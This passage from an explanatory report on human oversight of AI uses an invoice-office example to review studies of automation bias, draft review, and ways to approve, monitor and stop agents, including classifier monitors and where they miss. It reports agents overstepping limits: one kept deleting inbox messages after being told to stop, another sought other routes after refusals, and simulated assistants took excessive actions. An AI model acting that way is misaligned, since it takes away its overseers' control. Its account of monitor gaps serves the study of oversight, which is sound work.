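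The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not show how many the new procedure missed. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity ...*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

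The trial discussed in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women ...* (2026) showed that the new procedure did not increase interval cancers by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance. That is a strong result for a procedure that needs little more than half the readings. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction, although Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in the article, welcomed one of 12%.

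Miranda Gómez also points out that the trial involved one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Sánchez adds that it did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Because the software both sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas, it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the sorting.

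In the invoice office, the equivalent would be for one clerk to check every payment and a second to check the riskiest. Checking only the riskiest 100 payments and leaving the other 900 unread goes further than MASAI, in which a radiologist read every mammogram. A closer precedent is a trial that Sánchez describes, in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. The software identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, meeting the targets set in advance for approval by the US regulator. It missed about one case in eight, so the decision to do without a specialist depended on how many missed cases were acceptable.

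## Checking suggestions and finished drafts

Once an office has decided which work a person will check, it has to make sure that the check finds errors. A clerk who checks an AI assistant's suggestions and a manager who checks a finished AI draft work under different conditions and tend to miss different errors.

### Many small decisions or one large one

The clerk makes about 1,000 small decisions a week, each in a few seconds. The office's list of account codes usually determines which code is right. But the clerk presses Enter both to accept a suggestion and to finish entering the invoice, so accepting a suggestion may not feel like reviewing anything.

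The manager makes a single decision about a document they did not write. People who write a report themselves know which facts they looked up and what they decided to leave out. The manager knows neither and has to infer both from the draft. The manager can check a total against the ledger, but no record shows whether two pages give a fair picture of the week.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to check independently. If the same is true in an office, the manager is more likely than the clerk to defer because the output is hard to check. The clerk's problem is staying alert through a long run of correct suggestions.

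### What misleads a reviewer

A reviewer who has already seen a suggested answer can be misled by it even with the evidence in view. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists looked at 50 mammograms and rated them, with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

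Seeing the answer first affects the manager differently, because a draft also reflects a choice about what the report should cover. If the draft opens with three paragraphs on late payments, the manager will probably spend the hour thinking about late payments rather than anything the draft left out.

Fluent writing can also mislead the manager. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Vague or clumsy passages in a colleague's report often show where the colleague was unsure, but a language model can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so its fluency is poor evidence of accuracy.

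A citation is useful only if somebody checks it, because the source may not exist or may not support the sentence. Some lawyers have cited fabricated cases in court, and Deloitte, a consultancy, gave a partial refund for a report with faulty references. In the invoice office, a paragraph that ends with an invoice number looks checked, but the model may have attached the wrong number.

An assistant that suggests a four-digit account code for an invoice can attach an explanation, such as "stationery, because this supplier sells paper". Explanations help the clerk check the code less than one might expect. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely work through each explanation, and cites evidence that they take explanations as a general sign of competence. If the supplier also repairs printers and this invoice is for a repair, a plausible reason for choosing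 stationery makes the clerk less likely to notice the mistake.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects people from a language model's mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

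Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the participants' first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the other three cases, it lowered them by about 28 points.

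The trial is good evidence that a short course and the freedom to ignore the AI do not prevent automation bias. It does not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups had it. Half the cases contained a planted error, which is probably far more than a physician would meet in practice. The results come from a preprint and cover 44 participants, while the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

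### Judging before seeing the suggestion

If seeing the answer first distorts judgement, an obvious remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before the software shows one. Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with two other "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, habitual decisions and push people to think. They asked 199 online participants to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

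Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to decide first, wait or click.

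| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with a forcing device | 27% | 57% |

The devices more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, the devices made no significant difference, which suggests that people who had to think harder also rejected some good suggestions. A forcing device is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a large payment to a new supplier. The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a simple delay.

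Participants also tended to like the forcing designs less, even though the designs helped them, but the average difference was small (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale) and could have been due to chance. They also rated these designs as more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that introduces forcing designs should therefore expect complaints, and should not choose between designs by asking the clerks which they prefer.

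Later evidence from medicine gives less support to deciding before seeing the AI's advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see a language model's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it before scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who saw it after. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. But the researchers planted no errors in the advice. Seeing advice early does little harm when it is mostly good, so the trial provides little evidence about how well each order protects against bad advice.

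The clinicians also influenced the model. Clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system, which had been told to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the model went first. Someone who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down their own answer but not show it to the AI until it has responded.

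A less demanding approach is to tell people which suggestions deserve suspicion. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, the effects of the two can't be separated. A green light could mislead physicians if all three models made the same mistake.

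If choosing a code took 30 seconds per invoice, requiring the clerk in the invoice office to do so before seeing the assistant's suggestion would add over eight hours a week. Doing this only for the 100 invoices with the highest value or the least familiar suppliers would add 50 minutes. The software could then show its suggestion and ask the clerk to look again only where the two codes differ.

### Doctors who edited flawed drafts

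The experiments above concern decisions with a fairly definite answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that they left open whether forcing devices would also work when people use AI to write text. A manager cannot easily write a report first and then compare it with the AI's draft, since the draft was supposed to save that work.

People can edit a draft without checking it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-written replies to patients' messages. Each doctor received 18 drafts and could edit them before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained significant errors: a misspelt medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise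 urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed four flawed drafts. On average, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each error. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged. For each draft, then, at least one in five doctors made an edit but left the error in, so an office can't treat edits as proof of careful review.

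Of the 20 doctors, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, because complacency tends to increase with a system's reliability. If so, a better model would produce fewer errors, but doctors might miss a larger share of them.

The simulation probably does not reproduce how doctors treat drafts for their own patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending, which suggests more caution than in the simulation. But those trials measured how much clinicians used and changed the drafts, not how many errors they caught.

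### When drafts arrive faster than people can review them

The doctors had 18 drafts to read, but in many workplaces AI also increases the number of drafts. The effect on reviewers is clearest in software development. Programmers submit each proposed change as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

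The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

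People reviewed more pull requests in total after the change, but many more also went unreviewed. For every 100 pull requests before the change, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. Afterwards there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unreviewed. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so they are weaker evidence of neglect than the missing reviews.

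It is less clear whether this did any harm. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, nor did they follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects that surface later and code that becomes harder to maintain. Many of the lost reviews may have been catching little, or the damage may not have appeared yet. The company was unusually keen on AI and had many new projects, so the doubling may be more than other firms should expect.

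Reviewers did not single out AI-written code for less attention. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to receive a human review, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for those with it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it had more to do with who submitted the code than with the use of AI.

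In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own any of the code. Projects approved work from contributors with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members, even though outsiders know the program less well.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The same advice applies to the invoice office. If the model starts drafting a separate report for each of five departments, the manager's hour on Friday becomes 12 minutes per report. Rather than skim all five, the manager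 would do better to check one or two properly and tell readers that nobody has verified the others.

### Checking a report claim by claim

A reviewer who reads a draft from top to bottom gives every sentence about the same attention and doesn't consider what the draft leaves out. A reviewer with limited time can do better by treating the draft as a list of claims. The procedure below is a practical suggestion based on the weaknesses described above, and it has not been tested.

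Suppose the model has drafted a two-page payment report that the company's directors use to decide how much cash to keep in the bank, and the manager has an hour to check it.

| Step | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Note what the report should cover before opening it | 5 | Disputes, the largest payments, next week's cash |
| List the claims | 7 | 24 claims |
| Rank them by consequence | 3 | 6 that could change what the directors do |
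| Open the source for each high-ranked claim | 24 | A supplier's deadline is wrong |
| Recompute the other figures | 7 | A percentage is wrong |
| Look for omissions | 6 | A $30,000 dispute is missing |
| Correct the draft and record what was not checked | 8 | 11 claims remain unchecked |

Before opening the draft, the manager takes five minutes to write down what the directors need to know this week. This helps the manager form an independent judgment, as a radiologist might by looking at an image before the software marks it.

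A claim is any statement that could be false, so one sentence may contain several. "Late payments fell by 33% because the new scanner is faster" makes one claim about a number and another about its cause. To rank the claims, the manager asks what the directors would do differently if each were false. In this draft, the six that matter most are the total paid, the cash needed next week, the details of three disputed invoices, and the claim that Norfield Print has agreed to wait until the 30th to be paid.

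The manager opens the bank statement, the payment schedule, the three dispute files and Norfield Print's e-mail, spending four minutes on each. The draft cites the e-mail correctly, but in it the supplier agreed to wait only until the 20th. A manager who checked only that the draft cited a source would have missed this, and the company would have paid ten days late.

Seven of the remaining claims contain figures. According to the draft, late payments fell from 48 to 36, a drop of 33%. The correct figure is 25%, or 12 out of 48. The model got 33% because it divided by the new number instead of the old one. The manager should also check the 48 and the 36 against the ledger, since a correct calculation still gives a wrong answer if the numbers are wrong.

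To look for omissions, the manager has to start with the office's records and check that each relevant item appears in the draft. The list of open disputes has four entries, but the draft describes only three. Those three descriptions are accurate, so checking them more carefully would never have revealed the fourth dispute, over a $30,000 invoice from a builder. The notes from the first five minutes also help, because they included disputes before the draft could influence how many the manager expected.

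That leaves 11 unverified claims, including the one about the scanner. The manager deletes any that the directors don't need and adds a line at the end of the report saying which remaining claims are unchecked. A director about to order three more scanners then knows to ask first. The line also makes it easier to establish later what the manager checked.

If the manager used to write the report in an hour and a half, the draft saves 30 minutes a week rather than 90, because checking it takes an hour. If the draft contained 20 high-ranked claims, opening their sources alone would take 80 minutes, and the manager would do better to request a shorter draft or write the report without the model. The office can also make checking faster by having the software link each claim to the record it came from. If that cut the time per source from four minutes to one, the manager could check all 24 claims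 in the time it now takes to check six.

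## Approving, monitoring and stopping agents

An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone has a chance to catch it, unlike a mistake in a draft report that a manager reviews first. The office therefore has to decide in advance when a person or other software can step in. The table lists eight ways of doing this, and most offices will need more than one.

| Arrangement | When it intervenes | How it usually fails |
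|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | Before the agent starts | A sensible plan leads to a wrong step, or the agent departs from the plan |
| Approval of each action | Before every action | The person stops reading the requests |
| Approval above a threshold | Before large or risky actions | Small errors go through and add up |
| Review of a completed batch | After the work, ideally before it takes effect | There are too many items, or the money has gone |
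| Live monitoring | While the agent works | The agent is too fast, or the watcher's attention drifts |
| Automated check that escalates to a person | Before each action | The check misses an error, or the person approves what it escalates |
| Limits on permissions and spending | When the agent reaches a limit | The limit is too generous, or somebody raises it to save time |
| Stop and undo functions | After something has gone wrong | Nobody notices in time, or the action is irreversible |

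### Approving a plan

Suppose the payment agent has to clear a backlog of 300 invoices and proposes to pay the oldest first. The manager sees that this would forfeit the early-payment discounts on the newer ones, so reading the plan for a minute improves how the whole batch is handled. But the manager cannot tell from the plan that the agent will confuse Norfield Print with Norfield Paints when it reaches the 212th invoice.

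People can also rely too heavily on an agent's plan when judging its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Many worked on a plan with the agent before it started, partly so that they would have less to check later. Several then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and judged the code by how good the plan seemed. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so these habits may be less typical elsewhere.

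Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. This gap may have causes other than better review of plans. A plan contains many choices, so users have more to disagree with than in a single command, which is usually harmless. They may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want something simpler. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors in plans and in single actions, then count how many of the errors users catch. Anthropic has published such a test only for actions.

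### Approving each action

For that test, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied.

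They stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. At that catch rate, a full review of the invoices cost more than no review at all. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but five out of six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

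The results give little support for adding a person as a second check behind the classifier. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, which raises the total caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). At their overall rate, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial environment, and the testers had no stake in it. A developer whose own company's database is at risk may read commands more carefully. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment. That number matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

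Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but Anthropic did not assign users to manual approval or the automated check, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

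### What an approval request shows

A person who reads every request may still approve a harmful one, because the reason to refuse it may come from several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

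Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
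| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from the full invoice rows, may have helped further, but with 20 people per display the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both displays led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. A wrong summary could also mislead reviewers, but the study did not test this. Violations are far rarer in most real work than in the study, so reviewers would probably be less alert.

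With the better displays, the clerk would spend 33 seconds on each payment, so the day's 200 payments would take nearly two hours instead of the half hour now available.

Uninformative approval requests also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm to users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a technical command rather than its effect on the files. "Run payment batch 14" would be an equally poor request to show the payments clerk, whereas "Pay $1,140 to Norfield Paints for an invoice from Norfield Print" would give the clerk a chance to notice that the names don't match.

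### An automated check that escalates

Software can check each of an agent's actions equally closely, however many there are. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions, the share of attack runs in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 43% to 5%. The agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless runs (83%), down from 104 (87%). That result depended on a full record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing and the software blocked whatever it could not assess, the agent completed 77% of the harmless runs.

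Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a commercial version. The agent may read files without a check, because reading changes nothing, and may edit files within the user's project, because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier. A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower analysis then reconsiders only those. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

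The second stage spares users many interruptions but lets more unwanted actions through. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. Among 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. The miss rate in the August experiment was lower, at 11%, perhaps because the planted commands were so clearly dangerous or because Anthropic had improved the classifier by then.

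Anthropic made automated checking the default in August 2026 and announced a wider rollout in October, but it still advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones a business and its customers are using. This advice is compatible with the human catch rate of 13.6%, because that rate describes people clicking through requests during other work. Anthropic concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully. Few people can examine hundreds of actions a day that carefully, so it makes sense to save their attention for a small number of important ones.

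A person may still approve an action that goes beyond the task after an automated check has escalated it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or refuse every action, and blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. In another group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked the seven 53.9% of the time, so having fewer requests to answer did not make people stricter.

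Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment may understate the benefit of fewer requests. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome even though it was outside the task.

### Thresholds and standing rules

An office can also decide in advance which kinds of action need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common procedure in which the software refuses forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Categories that are too broad catch many safe actions, while ones that are too fine take a lot of time to maintain.

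A third group in Yan's experiment set rules of this kind. Before the simulated day began, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went too far, reliably fewer than the group that had to decide on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan compared whole arrangements, so the experiment could not isolate why this group was more permissive when asked.

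A threshold that sends an action to a person protects the office only as well as that person reviews the action. A "never" rule does not depend on anyone's attention, and such rules blocked 31 of the excessive actions in Yan's experiment.

It would be a mistake to decide which actions need approval by looking at what people have usually approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A clerk's approval of 500 payments in a row, at nine seconds each, is poor evidence that such payments need no check.

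An approval limit on individual payments also does not account for their total. If the agent applies the wrong exchange rate to 150 payments of $900, each payment may fall below the limit while the combined error runs to thousands of dollars.

### Finding errors in an agent's records

When a person reviews a completed batch, the agent's record may be so long that they miss the error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

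In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the detailed record only if something seemed unlikely. Others had doubts but decided not to check.

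The second study tested three ways of summarising the record. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each one properly. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, though the displays were tested on different tasks.

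Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. They tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. A payment list that puts a green tick beside "supplier matched" could have the same effect, so it would be better to show the clerk both suppliers' names.

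The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took other shortcuts besides trusting the plan. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but tests can miss errors if they aren't thorough. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything that looked wrong. When they did not know a programming language or library, they often trusted the agent because they had little basis for disagreeing. One felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, although both could be wrong.

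Accounts staff could easily do the same. A clerk may assume the day's payments are correct because they add up to the total in the ledger, but the totals also agree when the right amount has gone to the wrong firm. Corrections also create more work. Developers said they had to review the agent's work again after each fix, because it might have changed something else.

They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most gave it short tasks and looked at the result, and a few noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. Some found that redirecting an agent partway through was unreliable, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. Watching would be even less useful with an agent that matches an invoice in a second or two. An alert when it pays 40 invoices in a minute, or pays the same supplier twice, requires much less effort from the clerk.

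### Limits, stopping and undoing

Limits on what an agent can access or spend work even when nobody is monitoring it. If the office normally pays out $200,000 a day, a daily cap of $250,000 at the bank would limit the losses from a malfunction that sent every payment twice. The cap would not stop a single $1,140 payment to the wrong supplier. Caps also tend to rise, because someone increases the limit for a busy week at the end of the quarter and forgets to lower it.

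A limit has to be part of a system that the agent cannot change. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A limit set at the bank works even if the agent ignores instructions. Refusing a single action may not be enough either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner refused several requests, but the agent kept looking for another way, which left the practitioner unsure whether the refusals still had any effect.

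A stop function should let the clerk cut off the agent's access to the bank, as well as send it a message asking it to stop. The clerk also needs to know when to use it, so an emergency switch depends on good monitoring, as Feng and colleagues point out. Stopping the agent partway through a task can leave records that don't match. If the agent has marked 120 invoices as paid but the bank has sent only 90 payments, restarting it without comparing the two records could leave 30 suppliers unpaid.

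Delaying an action that has no undo function can give people time to cancel it. The clerk can delete a payment with one click while it waits for the four o'clock bank run, but recovering it the next morning depends on the bank and the recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action is reversible, which would help the clerk decide which requests to spend more than nine seconds on.

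### An arrangement for the invoice agent

The office could combine these options as follows, using the approval thresholds from the earlier cost calculation.

| Part of the work | Arrangement | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rules | Approval of a plan | The manager approves the rules, and a second person must agree before anyone switches off a check |
| Routine payments to established suppliers, up to $1,750 | Automated check that escalates | The clerk examines payments where the name, account number or amount does not match |
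| Larger payments, and nearly all payments to new suppliers | Approval above a threshold | The clerk authorises each one at the bank, with the invoice, order and delivery record open |
| Suppliers' bank details | No permission for the agent | The clerk confirms changes by calling a number already on file |
| The day's payments as a whole | Spending cap, alerts and a stop function | The clerk can halt the run until four o'clock |
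| The completed week | Review of a batch | The manager checks a sample and corrects the rules |

Nobody has to approve every action or watch the agent live. Suppose 20 of the day's 200 payments need approval and the automated check holds another ten. If the clerk spends 15 minutes on each approval and three minutes on each held payment, the work takes five and a half hours a day, and the clerk no longer has to skim the other 170.

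The approvals and held payments would cost $1,100 a week in staff time. Suppose, as before, that 12 of the week's 20 errors are among the 100 payments needing approval, and the clerk catches 80% of them. If the automated check holds four of the other eight and the clerk recognises all four, between six and seven errors get through. The total weekly cost is $3,660, compared with $5,160 without the check. If the clerk mistakenly approves two of the four held errors, roughly the rate at which Yan's participants approved escalated actions, the total rises to $4,460.

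At present, a payment that the clerk has no time to read goes out anyway. The agent should send payments for approval throughout the day, because the clerk cannot review 20 of them carefully between half past three and four. Any payment not approved by four should wait until the next day, even though this will sometimes mean a late fee. A second person needs authority to approve payments when the clerk is away.

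## Testing whether human oversight catches errors

The arrangement for the invoice agent was based on the assumption that the clerk catches 80% of the errors in the payments they approve, but nobody has measured this. The payment records don't help much, because a wrong payment that the clerk approved looks like a correct one until a supplier complains. The office can't rely on a figure from published research either, because most studies of oversight are conceptual or use artificial checking tasks, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note. The office needs its own test, in which the manager plants a known number of errors and counts how many the clerk stops.

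### Planting errors that cannot take effect

Each week the manager adds four false payments to the 100 that need the clerk's approval. Each is a copy of a genuine payment with one detail changed. A marker hidden from the clerk makes the bank's system reject the copy even if the clerk approves it. After the clerk decides, the manager deletes the copy and makes sure the genuine payment gets its own review. The test takes an hour of the clerk's time a week, at 15 minutes per payment.

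The planted errors should vary in type and timing. The best ones to use are mistakes the agent has made before, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a manager who plants errors only first thing in the morning will overestimate the catch rate.

The manager also has to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. If a payment names the wrong supplier and the clerk queries only the amount, that should count as a miss, because the clerk may release the payment once somebody confirms the amount. The manager should record how many correct payments the clerk holds up, too.

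### What 28 catches out of 40 show

After ten weeks the clerk has stopped 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. With so few trials, luck could have moved the result a good way in either direction. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if the clerk missed several errors on the same bad afternoon.

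The manager can conclude that the review is worth paying for. With 12 errors per 100 payments, a loss of $400 per error and a cost of $10 per review, the review breaks even at a catch rate of about 21%, far below the bottom of the interval. But the manager can't tell whether the clerk meets the assumed 80%, or whether a colleague who caught 32 out of 40 is better, because a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

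More trials would narrow the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that the clerk goes on catching 70%.

| Planted errors | 95% interval | Weeks needed at four a week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% to 82% | 10 |
| 80 | 59% to 79% | 20 |
| 160 | 62% to 77% | 40 |
| 320 | 65% to 75% | 80 |

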